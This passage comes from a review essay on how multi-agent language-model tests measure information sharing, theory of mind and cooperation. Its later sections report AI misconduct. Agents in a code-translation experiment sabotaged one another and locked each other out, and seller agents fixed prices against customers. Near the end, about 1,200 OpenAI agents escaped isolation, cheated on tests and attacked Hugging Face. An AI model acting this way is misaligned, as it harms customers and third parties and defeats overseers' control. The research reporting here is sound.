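Li and colleagues used language models to read all 771 lost episodes and identify the one error that caused each loss. By this classification, about 60 per cent of the losses came from communication failures: an agent never sent a necessary fact, the team had no shared code, an agent misused or misread the code, or the code was too slow. About a quarter came from reasoning errors, such as getting the wrong answer from the manual. In the remaining 14 per cent, an agent either cut too early or, more often, kept asking for confirmation when it already had the right instruction.

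The best team, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a different pattern of failures. It lost only 30 episodes, 60 per cent of them because of reasoning errors. In those losses, its agents usually agreed on an efficient code but then used it to send a wrong answer.

The same language models also marked errors about partners, whether or not these had cost the team the bomb. (The simulator itself counted messages to agents that couldn't receive them.)

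| Error | Share of lost episodes |
|---|---|
| Acting on a guess about what a symbol means, or passing the guess on as fact | 74% |
| Relying on an ability the partner lacks, such as naming a colour to Blind | 67% |
| Leaving out the partner who needs a fact | 54% |
| Working out the answer for the present round and not for the round of the cut | 28% |
| Speaking to Deaf or gesturing to Blind | 19% |

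Only 18 of the lost episodes had none of the five errors. The last error in the table bears most directly on whether agents act on what they know, because the prompt had told every agent that Deaf can't hear and Blind can't see gestures. But the evidence comes from transcripts rather than from questioning the agents during play, so it can't always show whether an agent that spoke to Deaf had ignored the rule or lost track of it.

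It is also unclear how much these errors mattered. Messages to an agent that couldn't receive them occurred in 11 per cent of wins as well as 19 per cent of losses. Li and colleagues did not count the other four errors in episodes that teams won, so successful teams may have guessed at symbols nearly as often as losing teams and been luckier.

Some gestures towards Blind may even have been deliberate. Blind can't tell symbols apart but receives a blank for each one. In one episode, a copy of Gemini 3.8 Flash playing Mute made two gestures to mean wire 2, and Blind could get the number by counting the blanks. Mute could therefore communicate directly with Blind, which the coders' instructions had described as impossible.

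Three copies of Claude Opus 5 coded the episodes, and all three named the same decisive error in 80 per cent of them. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent readers would be. People reviewed only 157 episodes, all of which had needed a further ruling.

### Time to think, and a misleading hint

The ranking of the models is unreliable because they ran with different reasoning settings. Qwen 3.8 Flash, which came last, had its reasoning switched off. Li and colleagues then reran it on the same bombs, allowing it to reason more before each turn.

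| Reasoning allowed | Success | Ran out of rounds | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 75 | 97 |
| Up to 4,096 tokens | 30.6% | 41 | 109 |
| Unlimited | 59.7% | 60 | 27 |

With unlimited reasoning, Qwen would have come third. A little reasoning mostly helped teams act in time but did not make their actions more accurate. Unlimited reasoning cut wrong actions by almost three quarters. Success improved most on bombs that required several correct actions in a row, rising from 8 to 50 per cent on the harder variants. Much of the agents' apparent inability to consider their partners may therefore be a lack of time to do so. The study left out the strongest models available, which might do much better, and it has no human scores for comparison.

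Advice in the prompt helped less. The main experiment included a mild hint that agents should consider what reaches the listener. GPT-5.6 Luna won 40.7 per cent of episodes with this hint and the same share with no hint. It won 30.1 per cent with a stronger hint, which advised agreeing on a code first, and 20.8 per cent with a full "playbook", which listed every route a message could take. Wrong actions became rarer as the hints became more detailed, but the number of teams that ran out of rounds rose from 66 to 134.

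Li and colleagues say they can't tell whether the hints were bad or whether teams do worse with any prescribed procedure. The playbook does contain a mistake: it says Blind can only speak, but Blind's own instructions allow it to gesture too, and gestures are the only way it can reach Deaf. The playbook also tells the other agents to delay their first move until Deaf has invented a code, which may have used up rounds. A corrected version would be a fairer test of whether agents can follow advice about their partners.

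## What does a score in these tasks measure?

A low score doesn't show why a team did badly. Suppose the three agents that each start with one digit of a code earn one point out of a possible six. Red may have walked the wrong way and never come within range of the others. Green may have heard a digit and lost track of it. Blue may have believed that its broadcasts reach the whole board. Or all three may have met in the middle and repeated digits that everyone already had. Any of these could produce the same score, but only the last has much to do with reasoning about other agents.

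Researchers can tell such causes apart by changing one thing and running the task again.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Poor navigation | Supply the route | The score rises |
| Poor memory | Supply a full record of what the agent has seen and heard | The score rises |
| Misread rules | Quiz the agent on the rules, then reword them | Wrong answers, or a higher score after rewording |
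| Failure to ask | Let a program send the requests | The score rises |
| Failure to tell | Let a program deliver the facts | The score rises |
| Failure to listen | Swap an incoming message for one from another episode | The agent behaves as before |
| Unwillingness | Pay agents to share | Agents send more facts |

Yadav and colleagues used the controls for asking and telling in the company game. A program that delivers the facts makes up for an agent's unwillingness to share them as well as its failure to notice what a partner needs, so a further test is needed to separate the two.

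One control may not be enough, because a team can fail for more than one reason. Suppose a speaker reaches its listener in half of all episodes and, when it does, sends the right fact a fifth of the time. The team then succeeds in 10 per cent of episodes. Supplying the route raises this to 20 per cent, and supplying the message raises it to 50 per cent. But if the speaker never sent the right fact, supplying the route would change nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the agents could already find their way.

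Reading transcripts takes less work than running controls, but is less conclusive. *PARLEY* (2026) sorts 1,621 failures in two-player puzzles into coordination breakdowns (52 per cent), failures to adapt to feedback (36 per cent) and spatial reasoning errors (the rest). In one transcript, an agent tells its partner to move right, down and right again, and both moves to the right lead into obstacles. *PARLEY* classes this as a failure to keep track of progress, but an agent that had misread its map might give the same directions. *MASBench* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with incomplete team answers, which don't by themselves show whether the missing fact was unavailable, poorly communicated or left out at the end.

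A broader control is to reveal every private fact to every agent. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used this control to screen 300 tasks in a simulated house, where agents have private facts and can send a limited number of messages. Any task that agents still failed with all the facts was rejected. Without this check, 51 per cent of the generated tasks would have been physically unsolvable, and failures on them would have looked like bad communication. The check screens tasks rather than models, so a weak model may still fail an accepted task because it can't find its way around the house.

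### SocialGrid: separating walking from judging

*SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poor navigation was hiding agents' ability to reason about others. SocialGrid is a gridworld modelled on the video game *Among Us*. In the standard game, five crewmates and two impostors share a building of four rooms, each 10 by 10 cells. Crewmates walk to task stations and repeat an action there 3, 8 or 13 times. Impostors kill crewmates and try to look innocent. An agent sees at most four cells in each direction. At regular intervals, and when somebody reports a body, the survivors vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they finish their tasks or eject both impostors.

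The agents in SocialGrid do not talk before they vote, so they have to judge one another by what they have seen. (An appendix mentions statements that agents write when they vote, but the main description rules out communication.) SocialGrid therefore tests detecting deception, not sharing facts. It is useful here for its control, a path-finding program that puts the best next action in the agent's prompt. Shindo and colleagues call this program the Planning Oracle, but unlike the oracle in SymmToM, it gives the agent no information about what other agents know.

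The first experiment had seven crewmates and no impostors. Eight open models with 14 to 120 billion parameters played 20 episodes each, with and without help. GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest, completed about half its tasks without help and all of them with it. The other models also improved substantially, but none completed all its tasks. Without help, smaller models often stood idle or kept repeating an action that didn't work, while GPT-OSS-120B kept moving but sometimes retraced its steps.

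In the second experiment, one model controlled the crewmates and another the impostors, with help switched on. Six models played 952 scored episodes. On average, 29.9 per cent of the crewmates' votes went to an impostor, compared with the 33 per cent expected if each crewmate voted at random among the other six players. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 32 per cent and the worst, Gemma 3 27B, 26 per cent. In separate runs on maps of different sizes, detection stayed near 33 per cent with and without help.

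So the help greatly improved task completion, but the votes stayed as poor as before. This is good evidence that navigation wasn't the main obstacle to detection. Shindo and colleagues also conclude that the models have a fundamental deficiency in social reasoning, which is less certain for several reasons.

The chance that a random vote is right changes during a game. For a crewmate, it is 40 per cent after one other crewmate has died and 20 per cent after the crewmates have ejected one impostor. The published accuracy across all 64,184 votes is 40.2 per cent in one table and 43.1 per cent in the text, perhaps because long games contribute more votes. Whether either figure is better than random voting depends on who was still alive at each vote.

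The agents may also have had little evidence. In 15.7 per cent of votes they wrote that they lacked it, and even votes that cited something concrete, such as a killing, were right only about half the time. Nobody has worked out how well an ideal observer could vote from the same views. Researchers could test this explanation by showing voters a complete log of the game. If accuracy stayed near chance, the voters' reasoning would be at fault, and if it rose, they had lacked evidence or forgotten it.

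Help with navigation also affects the results, because it gives impostors routes to their victims. Impostors won about 93 per cent of games. The researchers set reasoning to low for GPT-OSS-120B and switched it off for the DeepSeek and Qwen models. This choice can matter a great deal, as it did in the bomb game. None of the models was among the strongest of 2026.

### Informative messages and influential messages

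A message between agents can be informative and still have no effect. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms *positive signaling*, which means that an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, and *positive listening*, which means that messages change what the listener does.

Suppose a key is in the left room in 80 of 100 episodes and in the right room in the other 20. Agent A sees the key and always sends x for left and y for right. Agent B can't see it and always goes left. A's message identifies the room every time, which conveys 0.72 bits of information per episode, so there is positive signaling. There is no positive listening, because B would go left whatever A sent. The team still succeeds 80 times, and in each of those episodes B goes where the message points, so someone reading the transcripts could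 easily believe B was following A's directions.

An intervention exposes the difference. Researchers intercept A's message and give B a symbol chosen by a coin toss.

| Successes in 100 episodes | A's own messages | Random messages |
|---|---|---|
| B always goes left | 80 | 80 |
| B follows the message | 100 | 50 |

Lowe and colleagues turn this into a measure, the causal influence of communication. For a given situation it is in essence

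Σ p(m) p(a | m) log₂ [p(a | m) / p(a)]

where the sum runs over the messages m that B might receive and the actions a that B might take. With x and y equally likely, the result is 1 bit if B follows the message and 0 if B always goes left.

In one experiment, two trained agents saw a table of payoffs, exchanged symbols and then each chose an action. The payoffs changed every round. One agent's symbols clearly predicted its next action, but in 89 to 99.9 per cent of games, depending on the size of the table, changing the symbol had almost no effect on the other agent.

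The researchers then trained new agents whose messages were replaced with random ones, so the symbols an agent chose could no longer help the other agent. In the smallest games, the statistical link between an agent's symbols and its actions was still about as strong as before (0.198 compared with 0.202). The link almost vanished (0.028) when each agent used separate networks for speaking and acting, which showed that it had arisen because one network produced both outputs. The listeners also had little reason to pay attention to messages, since they could predict the other agent's actions almost as well from the payoffs alone.

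Replacing a message with a real one from another episode is a better test than deleting it. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may fail after a deletion because the input is unfamiliar, even if the messages contained nothing useful. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, applied the replacement test to language models that pass each other internal states instead of text. On the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, receiving a message raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B by 15 percentage points. A message about a different problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so less than half of the improvement came from information about the problem being solved.

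On easier problems, however, the content of messages raised the same model's accuracy by about 5 points, while receiving any message at all lowered it by about 6. A comparison of teams with and without a channel would have shown only the net drop of 1 point.

Tests of influence can also produce mixed results. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), language models playing strategic games sent each other numbers. One analysis detected an effect on the receiver's decisions in 28 of 117 combinations of model, game and personality. When the numbers were random, it detected an effect in 3 of 53, about what chance would produce.

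*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) separates failures to ask from failures to use the answer. One agent knows an error code, and another has a manual with a yes-or-no entry for each of 16 or 64 codes. The first agent should send its code, and the second should reply with the entry. Teams of the small model Gemma 4 E4B left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 answers right. Guessing in those 32 exchanges and succeeding in the other 18 would give about 34 right answers, so failure to ask could account for the whole shortfall.

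In a larger version, Qwen3.5-27B received a complete manual of 1,024 entries but got 3 of 25 answers wrong. It got all 25 right when it could reason for longer, so the errors came from too little reasoning time, not from missing information.

### Does a high score show theory of mind?

A high score can also mislead. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) gives the criterion that no easier process should be able to pass a test of theory of mind. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* that much of the difficulty of current benchmarks comes from reading a story correctly and keeping track of what happens in it, which is an easier process.

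Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model turns the start of the story into formal statements, such as that Mary is in the bathroom.
2. It turns the rest into a list of actions of seven kinds: move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell.
3. An ordinary program carries out the actions in order, skips any that are impossible, and records the state after each one.
4. The language model answers the question with the help of this record.

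The table gives the percentage of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly on three benchmarks.

| Method | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reasoning in writing | 61.4 | 41.8 | 45.3 |
| With the list of actions | 77.4 | 79.6 | 74.7 |
| With the program's record | 88.3 | 88.8 | 80.0 |
| People | 82.5 | 93.5 | 87.5 |

The first FANToM figure averages a slightly different set of questions, on which the full system scored 78.5. Yi and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of these benchmarks comes mainly from tracking information reliably, and much less from reasoning about beliefs.

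One could reply that keeping track of who knows what is part of theory of mind. The program records the positions of objects, and also which agents have seen each object and heard each utterance. In the Sally-Anne story, this information separates Sally's view from the truth. Juneja and colleagues define theory of mind as the ability to track what others know, and by that definition the program performs a large part of the task. Its record resembles the first-order knowledge table in SymmToM.

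Some errors remain even with the record. Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of them on two of the benchmarks and attributed 27 to reasoning about beliefs or hypothetical situations. In one story, Karen opens a microwave, sees a bag of chips and leaves it there. GPT-4o had a correct record of what she had seen, but it still had to infer what she wanted from what she did, and it wrongly concluded that she was looking for chips.

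How much this matters depends on the task. In most information-sharing tests the agents' goals are public, so first-order reasoning requires little more than a reliable record of who knows what. The result therefore doesn't show that such tests measure the wrong thing. But GPT-4o answered well once it had a good record, which makes a low score weaker evidence that a model can't reason about beliefs.

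The score also depends on who writes the rules for keeping the record. In the full system, the researchers wrote them in advance, including the rule that people hear what others say in their presence. When GPT-4o had to write its own rules, it scored 74.9, 78.9 and 69.7 per cent, well below the full system but still far above its unaided scores.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They define theory of mind as a general model of how beliefs and desires cause actions, so it should work the same way in different settings. In one setting, Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket 50 steps away. The prompt gives the fruit he likes and what he believes each container holds, and GPT-4o predicts which container he will open. In a logically equivalent setting, the choice is between a film that starts in 5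 minutes and one that starts in 90.

GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48. When it had to infer desires from actions, the correlation was 0.18. These tests used a 2024 model, so they are weak evidence about current ones. A person might weigh a long walk and a long wait differently, so even someone with a theory of mind might not answer the same way in both settings. Still, the method can detect a system that has learned one kind of story but not a general rule.

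### Reporting and acting

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *literal* theory of mind, the ability to answer questions about what others believe, from *functional* theory of mind, which an agent needs when it acts with a partner. Juneja and colleagues measured both on the same tasks. On their hard set, seven models answered an average of 45 per cent of belief questions correctly, but none completed any task in all three attempts.

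That comparison exaggerates the gap, because it compares average success on the questions with success in all three attempts at a task. On single attempts, the models completed about 5 per cent of the hard tasks. The gap is still large, but the researchers had generated the hard tasks mostly from examples that models had failed to complete, which would lower task scores more than question scores. On the standard set, the gap often disappeared or reversed. Gemini Flash completed 42.5 per cent of those tasks but answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, so an agent can evidently act well without being able to report what its partner knows.

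### Scripts, copies and wording

Simple scripts can also score well. In SymmToM, a script that tracked nobody's knowledge beat the oracle. In the fruit test, a program that always answered "box" would agree with a model of rational choice 85 per cent of the time. In another task by Chu and Shen, two agents had to determine whether a product met an order. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications, they got all 60 answers right without either agent deciding what its partner needed. Scores from such programs show how well an agent can do without theory of mind.

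Agents can also coordinate by reacting to what they see. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) had a simulated human and a robot do household chores without sending messages. Seeing what the partner was doing reduced wasted effort for all four models tested. Having each agent predict its partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, although the agents then mentioned their partners far more often. The prediction step also lengthened the prompt, which may explain part of the loss. Either way, neither better coordination nor more talk about a partner is good evidence that an agent models its partner's mind.

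Teams of identical copies also have the advantage of shared preferences. Suppose two agents must meet in one of four rooms without talking, and a model chooses the red room 90 per cent of the time. Two copies will meet in about 81 per cent of attempts, without either considering what the other knows. If one copy plays with a model that prefers the blue room just as strongly, they will meet in about 6 per cent. Riemer and colleagues call for tests with varied partners, which would show when a team's success depends on shared preferences. The company game and the three-agent bomb test used only teams of copies.

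Agents running on the same model don't always benefit from it. In SocialGrid, crewmates identified impostors running on their own model 28 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for other models. Agents running on the same model can also play different parts, which a team's average score doesn't show. In the household study, the robot usually finished its share first while the human kept working, partly because only the human could do chores such as cleaning and pouring.

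Small changes in wording can alter what a test measures. In EnactToM, the private notes are supposed to give agents facts without explaining how to coordinate. When Juneja and colleagues relaxed their check on these notes, the success rate rose from 26.7 to 43.5 per cent because agents could follow advice in the notes instead of working out what their partners knew.

A prompt can also encourage the mistakes that researchers attribute to the model. Shindo and colleagues found that 62.8 per cent of the crewmates' votes relied on weak clues, such as another player's erratic movement. But their voting prompt listed erratic movement as suspicious, and many innocent agents in the game had trouble walking straight. Running the game again without that part of the prompt would show how many of these votes were due to it.

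## How do these tests relate to wider research on cooperation between AI systems?

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out an agenda for research on cooperation between AI systems, which includes information sharing. It lists communication among the capabilities that cooperation requires, along with understanding, commitments and institutions. According to *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

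The mazes, bombs and puzzles mostly test for miscoordination, in which agents want the same result but fail to achieve it. Conflict is rare because the agents have little to gain by harming one another, and collusion doesn't arise because no outsider suffers when they cooperate. The agents have no information to keep secret, and they usually receive their facts in a short list. Other researchers have changed each of these conditions.

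### When interests conflict

In a task with a common goal, whatever is best for the group is best for each agent. In a *social dilemma*, each agent does better by choosing an option that leaves everyone worse off if they all choose it.

Suppose agents A and B each have a fact that is worth three points to the other, and each loses one point by sharing it. If both share, each ends up with two points. If neither shares, both get nothing. If only A shares, A loses a point and B gains three. Whatever B does, A is one point better off not sharing, and the same goes for B. Two self-interested agents therefore end up with nothing when they could have had two points each.

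Neither the company game, where sharing is free, nor SymmToM, where it earns the speaker a point, is a social dilemma.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios with this and five other payoff structures. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios as short stories based on entries in a catalogue of AI risks. In one story, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival country faces the same choice. Each model played both sides, with no messages between them. A model's score is the percentage of cases in which its choices gave the highest combined payoff.

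| Game | What makes it difficult | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No Conflict | Nothing: each player's best choice is also best for both | 100% |
| Coordination | The two choices have to fit together | 80% |
| Chicken | Standing firm pays only if the other side gives way | 77% |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperating is best for both, but costly if the other side doesn't | 57% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each side gains by not cooperating, whatever the other does | 47% |
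| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to agree, but on different options | 47% |

Across all the scenarios, the models missed the best joint result 39 per cent of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the example with two facts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2 per cent. General ability doesn't explain the difference, since the older Llama 3.3 70B scored 84 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro only 9. Changes to the rules of the game improved results by up to 31 per cent, and adding a mediator worked best.

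The No Conflict scenarios, of which there were only 28, are the most similar to a shared maze because both players want the same outcome. The models almost never failed them. But in these scenarios, both players know everything that matters. This suggests that a common goal is easy to act on when both players have all the facts, and that much of the maze's difficulty comes from dividing the facts between the players.

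The Prisoner's Dilemma has the opposite difficulty, because both players know the facts but their interests diverge. A good score on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence about the other. Only GPT-5 mini was tested on both *GT-HarmBench* and the company game, so we can't tell from the published results whether models that share information freely also cooperate when doing so lowers their own payoff.

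The measure also counts only the two players' payoffs, so it misses any harm their cooperation does to others. In one of its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, with identical costs and instructions to maximise their own profit. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. The sellers shared information and coordinated well, but at their customers' expense.

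### When more facts make trade worse

Information about a trading partner can help an agent find a better deal for both or demand a larger share for itself. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested which effect was stronger. Ten models traded with copies of themselves, with each agent instructed to maximise its own gains. The researchers varied what each agent's prompt revealed about the others. One condition gave only rankings, such as which good the partner preferred, and another gave exact values and costs.

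The table gives the agents' combined gains as a percentage of the maximum possible. In the trades, two agents exchanged two kinds of goods. In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each named a price.

| Setting | Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
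| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In the auctions, a profitable deal can fail because each side knows what the item is worth to the other. Suppose a buyer values an item at 90 and the seller's cost is 40, so both would profit from a sale at any price in between. They name their prices at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least the seller's asking price. With little information, the seller might ask 50 and the buyer might offer 80, and they trade at 65. If each knows the other's figure, the seller may ask 80 and the buyer may offer 50, each expecting the other to accept a smaller profit, and no sale takes place. In the experiment, knowing the exact values led sellers to ask for more with all ten models and buyers to offer less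 with nine.

Exact values helped some models in the trades, such as Sonnet 5 and Luna, which had been finding poor exchanges and had room to improve. Sol and GPT-5.1 were already close to the maximum, and the extra detail mostly encouraged Sol to make counteroffers that took more for one side and reduced the total. When the agents had ten kinds of goods to trade, good exchanges were harder to find, and exact values raised the combined gains of nine models. Results were also nearly perfect when the exact values went to a mediator that aimed for the highest total.

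Extra information can't hurt an agent that decides alone and reasons perfectly, because the agent can ignore it. The same is true of a team with one goal whose members play as well as possible. Extra information can hurt traders because the other side also reacts to it. Agents in the trades could also reveal facts in conversation, but the comparison is between the prompts and doesn't measure how much the agents chose to reveal.

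### When some facts are secret

An agent may also have to keep a fact from a partner it is trying to help. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 160 workplace scenarios with three to five agents. In one, a manager, a personnel officer and a finance officer plan layoffs. The personnel officer has to work with both colleagues without revealing that a certain employee is on protected leave.

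Every fact has a label. Some facts may go to everyone, some only into a private message, and some to nobody. All the agents also get a guide to which role knows about which subject. Another language model then reads the conversation and gives four scores:

- *sharing*: whether agents sent the permitted facts to the right colleagues through the right channel;
- *seeking*: whether they asked the right expert for what they lacked;
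- *protecting*: how often they leaked a restricted fact;
- *speed*: how early they obtained the facts they needed.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the four measures, so one low score reduces it sharply. An agent with 0.9 on three and 0.1 on the fourth would get 0.52, compared with 0.7 under an ordinary average. An agent that never said anything would leak nothing but still score close to zero.

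GPT-5 scored highest of the six models, at 62 per cent. All six were poor at seeking information, even though the guide listed whom to ask. The agents tended to exchange most of their facts within four rounds or not at all. The seeking score may exaggerate the problem, because it counts only deliberate questions. An agent whose colleagues volunteer everything it needs has nothing to ask and earns no credit.

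Prompts about other agents' beliefs helped here. One raised GPT-4o's overall score from 15 to 40 per cent and cut its rate of serious leaks from 9.9 to 2.7 per cent. In the three-agent bomb game, however, detailed advice about partners made teams slower and less successful. The time available may explain the difference, since the bomb teams had as few as eight rounds and these agents had up to 60 turns between them. The task may also matter. The labels already mark what an agent must not say, so a prompt that makes it check before speaking could prevent many leaks even if the agent doesn't understand what others believe.

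Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CalBench*, tested discretion without explicit labels. Five assistants each manage one person's 16-slot calendar and cannot see the others. They have to arrange five three-person meetings, one after another. The calendars are 60 to 100 per cent full, so the assistants often have to move an errand or an earlier meeting, and some of these are more disruptive to move than others. For comparison, a program with access to all the calendars calculates the least disruptive schedule.

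The measure of lost privacy starts from an observer who gives every slot in a colleague's calendar an even chance of being occupied. It adds up how far messages move each of these probabilities from one half:

Σ |p(slot is occupied) − 0.5|

If A writes that it is free in slots 3 and 5 and busy otherwise, B knows A's availability for all 16 slots, and the measure is 16 × 0.5 = 8. If A writes only that slot 3 would suit it, the measure is 0.5. Zou and colleagues estimated the probabilities for language models by asking the models after each round what they believed, and counted only changes towards the truth. A separate check of the messages found more leakage, so the published figures are probably too low.

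The seven models scheduled between 77 and 93 per cent of their meetings, and those that revealed more information generally caused less needless disruption. Across the models, the correlation between information revealed and needless disruption was −0.80 when everything was equally costly to move and −0.36 when costs varied (calculated from the published averages). Zou and colleagues point out that an assistant that keeps quiet to protect privacy can deprive the others of the cost information they need to divide the burden fairly.

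However, models that revealed little didn't always cause more disruption. In the games with varied costs, GPT-5.4 mini revealed little and caused the most needless disruption, while Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less and caused the least. Only seven models took part, and they played in mixed groups, so each model's results also depend partly on its partners. The measure of disruption leaves out meetings that the assistants failed to schedule, which made up nearly a quarter of meetings for both GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 4 Maverick.

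Sharing more information is not always better. In AsymPuzl, the best strategy was to send everything in the first message, but the same strategy in the layoff scenario would reveal who is on leave. A model that habitually tells everyone everything could do very well in most small-world tests, so a high score on them is no evidence that it can keep information confidential.

### When the facts are buried in documents

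*TeamGym* has no secrets or conflicting interests, but it takes its facts from real contracts, tax rules, company filings, medical papers and program code. For each problem, the researchers identified a set of decisive facts that together are enough for the right decision, but not if any one is missing. For example, to decide whether a supplier owes a penalty, an agent might need to know the deadline in the contract, the date of delivery, and a clause that excuses delays caused by strikes.

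Across eight models, dividing the decisive facts among a team lowered success by an average of 22.9 percentage points, and making team members find their facts in the source material lowered it by a further 19.9. Small-world tests mostly measure the first kind of loss, because they give each agent its facts directly. If these averages are typical, such tests leave out nearly half of the drop in success that a working team would have.

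Some of the further loss occurs even when agents have found the facts. In one experiment with 44 tax problems, some team members had decisive facts and others had none. The teams succeeded about 70 per cent of the time when the uninformed members had nothing to read. When those members received source documents, success fell to 21 per cent, although the informed members had the same facts as before. Removing the uninformed members' messages just before the final decision raised success to 69 per cent. The decisive facts had reached the decision maker, but the other messages had obscured or contradicted them.

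Very short messages also hurt performance. On two sets of legal problems, increasing the message limit from 32 to 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 55 to 79 per cent. Doubling the limit to 256 tokens brought no further gain.

The researchers also trained a small model to coordinate a team that reviewed contracts. It learned to question every member, although the researchers had not directly rewarded this, and its average score rose from 12 to 22 per cent. On merger agreements, which were not in its training, it again questioned every member in all 26 cases, but its score barely changed, from 5.1 to 5.6 per cent. This failure to improve on a related kind of legal document is a reason for caution about generalising from gridworlds to office work, which is a much larger change.

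### Messages that aren't true

In small-world tests, the facts that agents share are nearly always true, and the exceptions are mistakes by the sender. Anthropic tested how models cope with a liar. A listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't see. Four scripted scouts report on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lies at a fixed rate. The listener isn't warned about the liar, but can catch it when two other scouts contradict its report. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 stayed about 85 per cent accurate, while two Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

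In the hidden-profile task, by contrast, groups did badly because they gave too little weight to what one member knew. Anthropic notes that a single level of trust can't fix both problems, because an agent that becomes more suspicious of liars will also be more likely to dismiss a lone colleague who is right.

Agents may also not know one another's instructions. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

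One honest message about who had made each request might have prevented much of this. The agents' goals are public in SymmToM and most of its successors, so those tests can't show whether an agent would think to ask about another's goals.

### When nobody feels responsible

A team can also fail because no member looks for a fact that any of them could find. Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams of nine (one manager and eight programmers), all running on the same Claude model. The agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal.

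The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 of them, which made the average cost at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide which goal mattered more.

| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team against single agent |
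|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point |

The researchers attribute the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Each programmer wrote one part of the program, but they shared their files, so any of them could have run the whole program on patient data. Teams did this less often than single agents, noticed missed cases less often, and were less likely to fix the problem when they noticed it. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4.

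This is good evidence but not proof, because the analysis compares runs that happened to differ in these behaviours, and the language model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on the news task, at 3 points.

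The remedies are most relevant to research on information sharing. A group chat for the whole team helped some models on the sepsis task, but neither the chat nor having agents review one another's work was reliable. The best results came from making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements first. Better communication does little if no agent has looked for the problem that needs reporting.

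Agents can also avoid conflicts by depending on one another as little as possible. When Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game, agents running on older models proposed hundreds of conflicting changes that never became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent stuck to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with real work on shared files. The silent agents in the logic puzzle similarly succeeded by guessing where the objects belonged instead of asking. In both cases, measuring only success would have made the agents look like good collaborators.

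### Agents that gave up their own chances

The most striking case of agents sharing information freely outside a planned experiment occurred in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. Many of them went on to cheat on their tests and attack another company, Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main source on how they worked together.

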